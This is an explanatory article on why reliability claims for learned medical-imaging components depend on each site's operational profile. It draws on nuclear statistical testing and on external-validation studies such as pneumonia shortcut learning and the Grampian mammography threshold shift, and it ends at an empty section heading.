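# Variation between hospitals, cities and countries, and the certification of learned components against one operational profile

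## What is an operational profile, and why does a reliability claim need one?

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. The concept comes from software reliability engineering. A program has a failure probability only for a given operational profile, because the same code can fail often for one user and almost never for another who gives it different inputs. Engineers who assess reactor protection systems have worked with this fact for decades. It now matters for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a model that looks for fractures in X-rays or one that finds pedestrians in camera images. Each hospital, screening centre, city or country that uses such a component is a site with its own profile, but a manufacturer would usually like one set of test results to cover them all.

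### Demands, profiles and the probability of failure

The basic unit is the demand: one occasion on which the component must respond. For a fracture detector it is one X-ray, for a car's object detector one camera frame. For a reactor protection system it is a set of circumstances, visible in the sensor readings, in which the reactor has to shut down. The operational profile assigns a probability to every possible demand, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all demands *x*:

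pfd = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of demand *x* in use, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. F depends on the component and on what its users count as a failure, while P depends on where the component is used. If P changes, the pfd can change even if the software stays the same.

F takes only the values 0 and 1 because the formula describes a frozen, deterministic program, which fails on a given input either every time or never. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to the random failures of hardware that wears out. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, argue that probability still applies to systematic failures, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or on which untried inputs the program would fail. The same is true of an image classifier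 with fixed weights, which always gives the same answer for the same pixels but may receive pixels that nobody can predict.

The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. Strigini and Littlewood define the size of a fault as the probability that a randomly chosen test case triggers it, and sizes vary enormously. Zhao recalls an older study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Even the 5,000-year figure depends on the operational profile, because a user whose daily work included the triggering input would encounter the fault every day.

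Later authors, including those who write about image classifiers, usually cite John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs for the idea of an operational profile. His *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) calls the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and proposes using it to decide where development and testing effort should go. For telephone software, the profile can be a short table. An example in Musa (1999) begins with an answered voice call without a pager (probability 0.18), the same call unanswered (0.17) and a fax call (0.15). Strigini and Littlewood report from Musa's experience that 20% of the operations in one AT&T telephone system made up 90% of its use. Working out a profile took between a person-week and a person-year, depending on the project.

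### Statistical testing and the Sizewell B example

An operational profile lets testers estimate reliability through statistical testing, in which a random process generates test cases with the same probabilities they would have in use and the testers count failures. A leading application is nuclear protection systems, which monitor quantities like temperature, pressure and neutron flux and trip the reactor if they leave the safe range. British safety assessments need a figure for how often such a system, including its software, will fail to trip the reactor. Bishop and Povyakalo report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) that engineers put the computer-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure per demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000.

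The size of the test follows from a short calculation. If the true pfd were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through N independent demands without a failure would be 0.999 to the power N, which falls to 1% at N = 4,603. A system that bad, or worse, would therefore pass a test of 4,603 demands at most 1% of the time, so testers who see no failure can claim a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give this figure for a test of 5,000 demands at a reactor they do not name. They add that the target was modest because other defences backed up the software, including a simple secondary system that contained no software. Accounts differ on whose idea such testing was. Littlewood and Wright say that the utility volunteered it, outside the licensing process, whereas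 Bishop and Povyakalo say that the Sizewell B test was part of a confidence-building programme that the regulator required.

British nuclear engineers still work this way. EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment for the UK EPR reactor design, with potentially 50,000 more on a simulator, according to the regulator's paper *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* (ONR). EDF Energy slides by Kuball (2024) describe drawing random tests from a model of the device's anticipated use to get an upper bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

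The bound holds only under conditions, and the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 spells them out. For systems that must act only rarely, Bishop and Povyakalo list five:

1. The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands in operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
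4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. None of them fails.

A reactor protection system can meet most of these without much trouble. It normally resets after each trip, so one run does not affect the next. Failures are easy to recognise, because every simulated incident ought to end in a shutdown. The number of tests runs into the thousands anyway, and after a failure the engineers have to correct the software and start again. (Littlewood and Wright object that simply repeating the same test is too lenient when the failure came early. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, their rule asks for a further 5,635 clean demands.)

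Matching the tests to actual use is the hard condition to meet. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post, quotes the clause: "Test data distribution equal to distribution for demands during on-line operation." In practice, testers group similar demands, such as one type of reactor incident, into demand classes and test each class in proportion to its frequency in use. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that the standard's estimate cannot be used if the test and operational profiles differ, and derive a looser bound for that case.

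Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that "equal" means identical, not merely similar. Their example is software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's operating records contain no such episodes, since nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. A new customer's inputs match those records except that they occasionally include the switching combination. If that happens on one demand in 200, the pfd at the new site is at least 1 in 200, however many thousands of failure-free demands the old records hold. Ladkin and Littlewood also complain about developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation without checking that the conditions apply, and they find the standard's guidance on the subject, Annex D of Part 7, sparse and sometimes misleading.

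Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* shows that the third edition revises Annex D and that voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 2010 edition remains the published one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor.

### One detector, two hospitals

An invented example shows what the matching condition means for a learned component. A fracture detector is assessed only on X-rays that contain a fracture, so every failure is a miss. These X-rays fall into two demand classes, easy and hard, and the detector misses 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Hospital A sees few hard cases, while hospital B, perhaps a trauma centre, sees many.

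| Profile | Easy cases | Hard cases | pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% |
| Equal mix of A and B | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7% |

The software is the same in every row, but out of 1,000 fractures it misses 19 at hospital A and 55 at hospital B. A manufacturer who tested on an equal mix of the two would report a miss rate of 3.7%, which is nearly double the true rate for A and about a third below the true rate for B. The 3.7% figure assumes that 30% of cases are hard, which is not true of either hospital. Strigini and Littlewood met the same problem with control systems that one supplier installs in many plants. They call the average profile "useless" for a dangerous plant that needs its own licence.

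Hospitals A and B differ only in their case mix, the shares of the different demand classes at a site, and this kind of difference is easy to correct for. Once someone has measured the two miss rates, they can calculate a new hospital's pfd from its share of hard cases, without testing the detector again. Even if that share is unknown, the pfd must lie between 1% and 10%. Strigini and Littlewood allow this shortcut for software that runs in several modes, such as a spacecraft's launch, orbit and landing, provided that the reliability within each mode does not change from one environment to the next.

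The condition can fail. A hospital C could have the same 10% share of hard cases as hospital A, but with most of them coming from an old portable X-ray machine, and the detector missing 20% of them. The detector's pfd at C would then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Someone who counted the hard cases at C and applied the earlier miss rates would get 1.9%, and the count would not reveal the error. The only way to find it is to test the detector on X-rays from C whose correct reading is known. C differs from A in its within-class failure rate, which is how often the component fails on demands of one class.

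A frozen program can have different failure rates on the same class at different hospitals because a class contains many demands, and their distribution within the class can vary. In Strigini and Littlewood's formula, the probability of an input is the probability of its mode multiplied by the probability of the input within that mode, summed over the modes. Case mix is the first of these factors. The within-class failure rate is a pfd calculated from the second, which is different at hospital C because its hard X-rays differ from those elsewhere. An assessor could split the class into hard cases from portable machines and hard cases from fixed ones, which would turn part of the difference between the hospitals into a difference in case mix, but each new class would need its own set of tests. If every class contained a single demand, each rate would be 0 or 1 and the same everywhere, but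 nobody could run that many tests.

Sites can also define failure differently because, as Zhao notes, users may have different requirements. A hospital that wants every hairline crack flagged will count misses that another hospital would accept, so F changes as well as P.

### Why images are harder than reactor incidents

Safety analysts already keep a list of the incidents, or demand classes, that a reactor's protection system must handle. Engineers who know the plant can judge how frequent each one is, and a simulator can generate the sensor readings that go with it. An X-ray department has no such list. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the pfd formula to image classifiers as a probability of misclassification per input, which requires a probability for every possible image. They demonstrated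 the calculation on a toy problem whose inputs are points in a square. They cut the square into 250 × 250 cells, estimated the failure rate and probability of each cell, and added up the products. An input of two numbers therefore needs 62,500 cells. Every further number multiplies the count by 250, and an image of only 100 × 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers. In its plain form the method does not scale to such images, and Zhao and colleagues name scalability and the shortage of labelled data as its main difficulties.

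Describing each input variable separately does not help either. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that processes hospital patients, of whom 45% are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that treats sex and pregnancy as independent will make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men. Pixels depend on their neighbours in far more complicated ways, so a separate distribution for each pixel would give almost no information about which images occur.

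Testers can avoid describing the profile by using a sample of recorded images, as ordinary accuracy testing does. This estimates the pfd, but for the profile of the test set. Zhao and colleagues warn that the people who collect training data normally balance it, because they want the model to do well on every category. Test data balanced in the same way doesn't reflect how often each kind of case occurs in use. A fracture test set with equal numbers of easy and hard cases would give a miss rate of about 5.5%, the same as hospital B's, even if no real hospital had that mix of cases. The correct answers are also less certain for X-rays than for a reactor, which either trips or does not, because the reference label for an X-ray is usually somebody's reading of it.

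In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) knew of only two recent works on testing machine learning that explicitly took the operational profile into account. For a hospital, an assessor can realistically obtain a list of demand classes with their shares, and some recorded images for each class. Strigini and Littlewood caution that such a list leaves the probabilities within each class unspecified, so two hospitals with identical lists can have different failure rates within the same class.

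## How much does a medical imaging model's performance vary between hospitals and patient populations?

Researchers who test imaging models rarely report a pfd. They report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. These convert easily to a pfd if diseased and healthy cases form two demand classes. The miss rate (100% minus sensitivity) and false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) are then the model's failure rates within the two classes, and the share of patients with the disease is the case mix. If sensitivity or specificity differs between two hospitals, the cause is a difference in the kind of cases within a class, in how people label them, or in the decision threshold (the score above which the model's output counts as positive), rather than in the case mix.

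Most of the evidence comes from external validation, which means testing a model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. Many papers give only the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a model can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still miss more disease there, because more diseased cases score below a threshold chosen elsewhere.

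### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

The best-known result dates from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier, to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network at Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed it, than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Indiana served only as an outside test. The journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gives these AUCs:

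| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Indiana test set | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between home and outside performance, and outside performance was significantly lower in three. Two of these were straightforward losses, with the NIH model doing worse at Mount Sinai and the Mount Sinai model doing worse at NIH. Neither model did significantly worse at Indiana, but this is weak reassurance because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals there extend about 0.08 either side of the estimate.

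The remaining comparison has the largest apparent drop, from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 at Indiana, mostly because the pooled figure is too high. The same model reached only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones, both below its result at Indiana.

Pooling inflates the AUC because a model can use the source of an X-ray to help predict pneumonia. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other X-rays came from NIH. If every Mount Sinai X-ray is ranked above every NIH one, using only the hospital, the pneumonia case ranks higher in about 73% of pairs of one pneumonia X-ray and one other X-ray, and ties in another 25%. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues computed 0.861 for this ranking.

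A network can easily identify the hospital from the image. One trained to do this named the right hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the analysis divided each image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

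A second network also told apart X-rays from different sources within one hospital. It separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only later, when they looked through the images by hand. Training a model for a single hospital therefore does not remove the problem.

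A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the team drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger institutions. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of cases between the institutions varied, which isolated its effect. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on data from the two training institutions and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first figure rose to 0.899 and the Indiana figure fell to 0.641. The rise is clear, but the fall is about as large as the uncertainty left by Indiana's 39 cases. Researchers now call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the disease in its training data but may not do so elsewhere.

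The rest of the gap is harder to explain because the patients, the equipment and the labels that determine what counts as a model error all differed between sites. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines at the bedsides of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from written radiology reports also counted pneumonia more liberally than the labelling at the other two sites.

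Differences in AUC can also look smaller than they would feel to a screening department. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the model caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. At that setting the Mount Sinai model correctly left 43% of the other X-rays unflagged at home, 18% at NIH and 9% at Indiana, where the loss in AUC was not significant. (One or two hard cases fix the threshold at Indiana, so the 9% is rough.)

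Developers can try to train a model not to use a shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier whose training discouraged it from using the view position, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest front to back or back to front. Bedside X-rays are usually taken front to back, so the view is a clue to how ill the patient is. The model did better than a standard network on data from outside hospitals, but the method only works for cues that developers have already identified.

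### How often performance falls, and by how much

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to April 2021 that compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Performance fell on the external data for 70 of the algorithms. It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42, and by at least 0.10 for 21. An overlapping review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average loss of 6% across 77 studies from 2015 to 2019, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

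These counts include only results that researchers chose to publish. Yu and colleagues acknowledge possible publication bias and note that external datasets were typically smaller than internal ones. The studies also covered too many different diseases and performance measures for a pooled estimate. If teams hold back failed external tests, the true losses are larger. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes the review's explanation for the largest gain, which is that the external data were a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. An unusually easy or hard test set can hide or exaggerate a loss.

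Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the gap. They had expected algorithms with more training data to have a smaller gap, but neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that supplied it made a statistically significant difference.

More recent evidence is mixed. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six studies of CT and MRI models from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external results. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. For a commercial prostate cancer detector, the AUC fell from 0.95 internally to 0.91 externally, and sensitivity and specificity each changed by one percentage point.

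The outlier was a model that looks for neck fractures on CT scans. Its sensitivity was 85% on home data and 86% on an outside group of older trauma patients, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. Out of 100 people with no fracture, it would raise a false alarm for 30 instead of 6. If one scan in ten shows a fracture, the pfd rises from 6.9% to 28.4%, and the increase comes from false alarms. Suleman and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias because its researchers selected 50 scans with a fracture and 50 without, instead of including patients as they arrived. With only 50 healthy scans, the true specificity could easily be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The outside group also differed in both age and place, so the study can't separate their effects. The reviewers suggest that older patients' anatomy or poorer scan quality may explain the drop, but nobody measured either.

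A model's AUC can stay almost the same while its sensitivity and specificity change. For a chest CT model for COVID-19 in the same review, AUC went from 0.91 to 0.90, but sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. A fixed threshold produces this pattern when scores are lower overall at the new site. The model still ranks patients almost as well but misses about a third more of the diseased ones, which the new hospital could correct by choosing its own threshold. This would not restore the neck-fracture model, which produced more false alarms without gaining sensitivity.

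*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (July 2026), an audit of 100 studies of eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans, found a median AUC loss of 0.09, three times Suleman and colleagues' figure. It mainly tested whether the facts that papers normally report could predict the loss. The auditors recorded 13 of these facts, including the size of the training set, the type of network, whether the training data came from several centres, and the difference in human development between the training and test countries. They then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and checked its predictions on studies left out of the fitting. Its R² was −0.61, which is worse than predicting the average loss every time (an R² of 0). With only the first three facts, R² was −0.34, and it fell as the auditors added more.

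This agrees with Yu and colleagues, but the audit deserves less weight than its size suggests. Its search returned exactly 100 records and the auditors kept all of them, whereas Suleman and colleagues kept six out of 318. A random forest with 100 data points can also miss a modest relationship. Even so, two reviews using different methods found nothing in published papers that a hospital could use to predict the size of its own loss in performance.

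### Eight lung cancer models and nine groups of patients

Comparing several models on the same patients helps show whether a poor result comes from the model or from the patients. Li (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, ran eight models on nine groups of patients with pulmonary nodules, small spots on the lung that are usually benign but sometimes cancerous. The groups ranged from 115 to 898 patients, with data from 2002 to 2021. Some nodules were found in screening and others by accident on a scan for another purpose, and one group consisted of nodules suspicious enough for a biopsy.

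Three of the models illustrate the range. Brock is a regression formula that uses the patient's age and sex and a radiologist's description of the nodule. Sybil is a neural network that reads a whole chest CT. DeepLungIPN combines a scan with clinical facts and a blood marker. Their AUCs on six of the groups were as follows, with a dash where the necessary data were missing:

| Patients | Share with cancer | Brock | Sybil | DeepLungIPN |
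|---|---|---|---|---|
| National screening trial, with nodules | 16% | 0.789 | 0.879 | – |
| Vanderbilt, incidental nodules | 65% | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.856 |
| Pittsburgh, incidental nodules | 41% | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| DECAMP (12 centres), incidental nodules | 49% | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.742 |
| Colorado, incidental nodules | 50% | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.851 |
| Vanderbilt, biopsied nodules | 62% | 0.497 | 0.623 | – |

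Li concludes that the models "failed to generalize well" beyond the settings and sites of their training data. That is broadly right for Sybil, which was trained on the screening trial. All three models in the table did best in Pittsburgh and, outside the biopsy group, worst in DECAMP, a study of military personnel. Familiarity with the site cannot explain this order, because DeepLungIPN had DECAMP patients in its training data and none from Pittsburgh. A more likely reason is that the DECAMP researchers had matched their cancer patients and controls on nodule size. Size is one of Brock's inputs, and matching makes it useless for telling the two groups apart. The biopsy group is hard for a similar reason, since doctors had already sorted out the obvious cases. Much of the variation in the table thus comes from how the patients in each group were selected.

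Li also tried to separate the effect of the site from that of the clinical setting. Sybil's AUC was 0.881 in the screening trial and 0.779 in Vanderbilt's screening programme, which is the same setting at a different site. An older network that reads a single scan had AUCs of 0.644 and 0.662 on two Vanderbilt groups from different settings. Li takes such pairs to mean that performance drops more when a model moves between sites than when it moves between settings. The evidence is weak. One of the two Vanderbilt groups mixed screening and incidental patients, and the screening programme included only 24 people with cancer, so its AUC could be wrong by about 0.1 in either direction. The much narrower intervals in the paper describe the average of 1,000 resamples of the same patients. Li did not test whether the differences between groups were statistically significant.

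All eight models had already achieved an AUC above 0.75 on at least one separate group of patients, which Li required for inclusion. In the Radiological Society of North America article *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li concludes that a single external validation set is not enough to guarantee performance elsewhere.

### A fracture detector that held up, except at the wrist

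The strongest evidence that performance can stay similar between hospitals comes from a study of RBfracture, a commercial tool from the Danish company Radiobotics that marks fractures on X-rays of the limbs and pelvis. Researchers from Rotterdam, Copenhagen and Berlin ran it on 500 consecutive adult patients at a university hospital in each city. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026), which covers the paper published that August, sensitivity was between 80% and 86% and specificity between 93% and 96%, with no significant difference between the hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* (2025) gives AUCs of 0.90 in Copenhagen, 0.91 in Berlin and 0.95 in Rotterdam.

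The design rules out several explanations that the pneumonia study left open. Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) had one experienced radiologist review all 1,500 examinations, a reader from each hospital independently mark that hospital's cases, and another radiologist settle disagreements. The standard for identifying a fracture was therefore much the same at every hospital. They also fixed the tool's threshold in advance and did not adjust it for any hospital. The patients, X-ray practice and dates could still differ. Copenhagen's images came from 2018, Berlin's from 2021 and Rotterdam's from 2022, so a difference between hospitals could be a difference between years.

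There was one such difference, in wrists, hands and fingers, where the tool's sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. It therefore missed 25% of patients at the first hospital and 9% and 6% at the others, although the overall figures looked alike. As with the invented hospital C, a count of cases would not have revealed this within-class difference, and the miss rate from either of the better two hospitals would have predicted only about a third or a quarter of the misses at the first. The study's main finding is consistency, but the researchers recommend local validation and perhaps adjustments for particular body parts.

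*Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* tested a second fracture tool, trained on Indian data, on 14,311 X-rays at a Dutch medical centre. This tool also performed well per patient, with sensitivity and specificity both at 87.1%, but it found 60% of individual fractures, ranging from 7% of rib fractures to 90% of collarbone fractures. A test at one hospital cannot measure variation between hospitals, but that range shows how much the tool's performance would depend on a hospital's mix of injuries.

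### Age, illness and ethnicity

Most studies that compare hospitals also compare different kinds of patients. In Li's groups the average age ran from 59 to 69 and the share of men from 23% to 61%, and both varied along with the site, the scanner and the share of cancers, so nobody can say how much age or sex contributed to the differences in performance. Only 35 of the 100 studies in the July 2026 audit reported the age, sex or ethnic make-up of their training data.

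The type of disease is easier to study, because researchers can compare cases within one group. In the screening trial, Sybil's AUC was 0.899 for non-small-cell lung cancer, the common form, and 0.728 for the faster-growing small-cell form, though only 18 patients had small-cell cancer. On those figures, a hospital with more small-cell cancer should expect a worse result. Adjusting for cancer type would have failed at Vanderbilt, however, where Sybil's AUC was 0.701 for both types among patients with incidental nodules.

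Fracture tools also perform less well on some other groups of patients. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026), a study of hip and pelvic X-rays from several centres, reports notably lower specificity in patients with old fractures and only moderate sensitivity for pelvic fractures. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that a commercial tool was right on 74.8% of examinations of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. Both results concern the patients' bones and not the hospital, but such patients make up a large part of the operational profile of a specialist clinic that treats them.

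Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara, a mammography tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, before putting it into use. Many of the centre's patients have had breast cancer or are at high risk of it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) describes the test, which used four sets of 200 mammograms: cancers that radiologists had caught, cancers they had missed, healthy women, and healthy women who had earlier had breast-conserving treatment. The vendor's benchmark was for Transpara to give an elevated score to more than 90% of the caught cancers and a low score to more than 60% of the healthy women.

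Transpara rated 73% of the caught cancers as high risk and 19% as intermediate, which together meet the first benchmark. In about a fifth of the caught cancers, it gave a low score or marked the wrong place. It rated 36% of the missed cancers as high risk. The presenters warned that published results may not carry over to centres with many women who have had breast-conserving treatment, but AuntMinnie's account has no scores for either group of healthy women, where such an effect would show. A test at one centre also cannot separate the effect of the patients from that of the mammography machines, and a software upgrade to the machines can by itself shift a model's scores.

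Patients also change over time at a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which extended to January 2022.

A model can use a patient's race as a shortcut, just as it can use a hospital's metal token. Suleman and colleagues cite research by Yang and colleagues which found that networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models that relied on demographic cues did worse in new settings. They also cite earlier evidence that chest X-ray models underdiagnose Black patients. Such a model may fail more often on the same disease in one group than in another, so its pfd would depend on the population the hospital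 serves, even if every hospital used identical machines.

### Does broader training narrow the gap?

Training on medical data from many places may reduce the drop in performance at new hospitals. Pretraining on everyday photographs from ImageNet did not stop Zech and colleagues' networks from picking up the hospital's markers. Suleman and colleagues describe a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained jointly across five institutions beat single-site models on outside data. In another study they describe, training on a mixture of scan types and views raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by up to 8%. In their own six studies, models trained on data from several centres tended to lose less performance on outside data. They also report that adding synthetic lesions to the training images raised a multiple sclerosis model's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933, close to its 0.95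 on internal data.

Yu and colleagues found that the number of training institutions made no significant difference, which counts against this, but they studied older algorithms and made a coarse comparison. RBfracture has some of the broadest training data of any of these tools, with more than 320,000 X-rays from over 100 radiology departments on several continents. That may well be why its overall figures held up in three countries, but it did not prevent the gap at the wrist.

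## What happens when the scanner or its software changes?

Comparisons between hospitals seldom isolate the effect of the equipment. A change of equipment at one hospital is a better test, because the patients stay much the same while the images change. The best-documented case is from breast screening in north-east Scotland, where researchers ran a commercial AI tool on the records of the health board NHS Grampian and published the results in 2023.

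### The Grampian evaluation

The tool was version 2 of Mia, made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. It takes the four standard X-ray views of a woman's breasts and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, Mia recommends recalling the woman for more tests. The evaluation covered 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. All five of the service's mammography machines were Hologic's Selenia Dimensions model. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

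At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women, compared with 5.0% under the existing service, in which two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Yet Mia ranked the women well by likelihood of cancer, with an AUC of 0.95.

Kheiron used part of the local data, including 200 women with confirmed cancer, to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on each of four machines when the machine's software was upgraded from version 1.7 to version 1.8, according to the technical notes stored with each image. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new, roughly a threefold rise, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women a month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it, so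 the upgrade does not seem to have affected human readers' recall decisions.

Kheiron then calculated one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Together, these thresholds brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%. The table gives results for the 45,444 women whose data Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds. Sensitivity here is based only on the cancers that routine screening had found.

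| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

With the new thresholds, Mia raised false alarms for about 16,000 fewer healthy women but missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. The pfd, counting both kinds of error, fell from 47.6% to 12.4%. Specificity still ranged from 85.0% to 88.7% across the five machines, a statistically significant difference even though they were all the same model.

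### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A classifier calculates its score from pixel values. New software on an X-ray machine can change how the machine turns the detector's signal into a picture, for example its contrast or sharpness. The same healthy breast then produces different pixel values than before the update, and so gets a different score. If most women's scores rise and the threshold stays the same, more women score above it.

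Suppose a model scores mammograms from 0 to 100. Healthy women score 30 on average and women with cancer 60, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 45. One upgrade adds 10 points to everyone's score. Another instead leaves healthy women's scores alone but blurs the signs of cancer, so that women with cancer average 45.

| Situation | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | AUC |
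|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any upgrade | 45 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 10 | 45 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 10, new threshold | 55 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| Signs of cancer blurred | 45 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.86 |
| Signs of cancer blurred, new threshold | 30 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 0.86 |

Adding 10 points to every score does not change the ranking of the women, so the AUC stays the same. At the old threshold, however, false alarms among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, rise from 66 to 305. Raising the threshold by the same 10 points restores the original results. This kind of change is a threshold shift, and finding the new threshold is called recalibration.

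Blurring does a different kind of harm, because many women with cancer now score lower than many healthy women. A lower threshold can bring sensitivity back to 93.3%, but only by raising a false alarm for half of the healthy women. No threshold restores the original performance, so the remedy is to retrain the model or get better images.

A threshold shift can barely change the AUC, even when the test data include it. If only half the machines in the example had the upgrade that adds 10 points, the AUC over all the women would be 0.97 instead of 0.98. Grampian's AUC of 0.95 also covers images from both software versions.

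The problem at Grampian looks mostly like a threshold shift, since new thresholds removed most of the excess recalls and left Mia with a higher sensitivity than the first human reader. But there is little evidence on how well Mia ranked cases after the upgrade. Only 66 of the 450 cancers in the data came from upgraded machines, and Kheiron needed 35 additional cancer cases from one of those machines to set the second threshold reliably.

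### The follow-up at the same service

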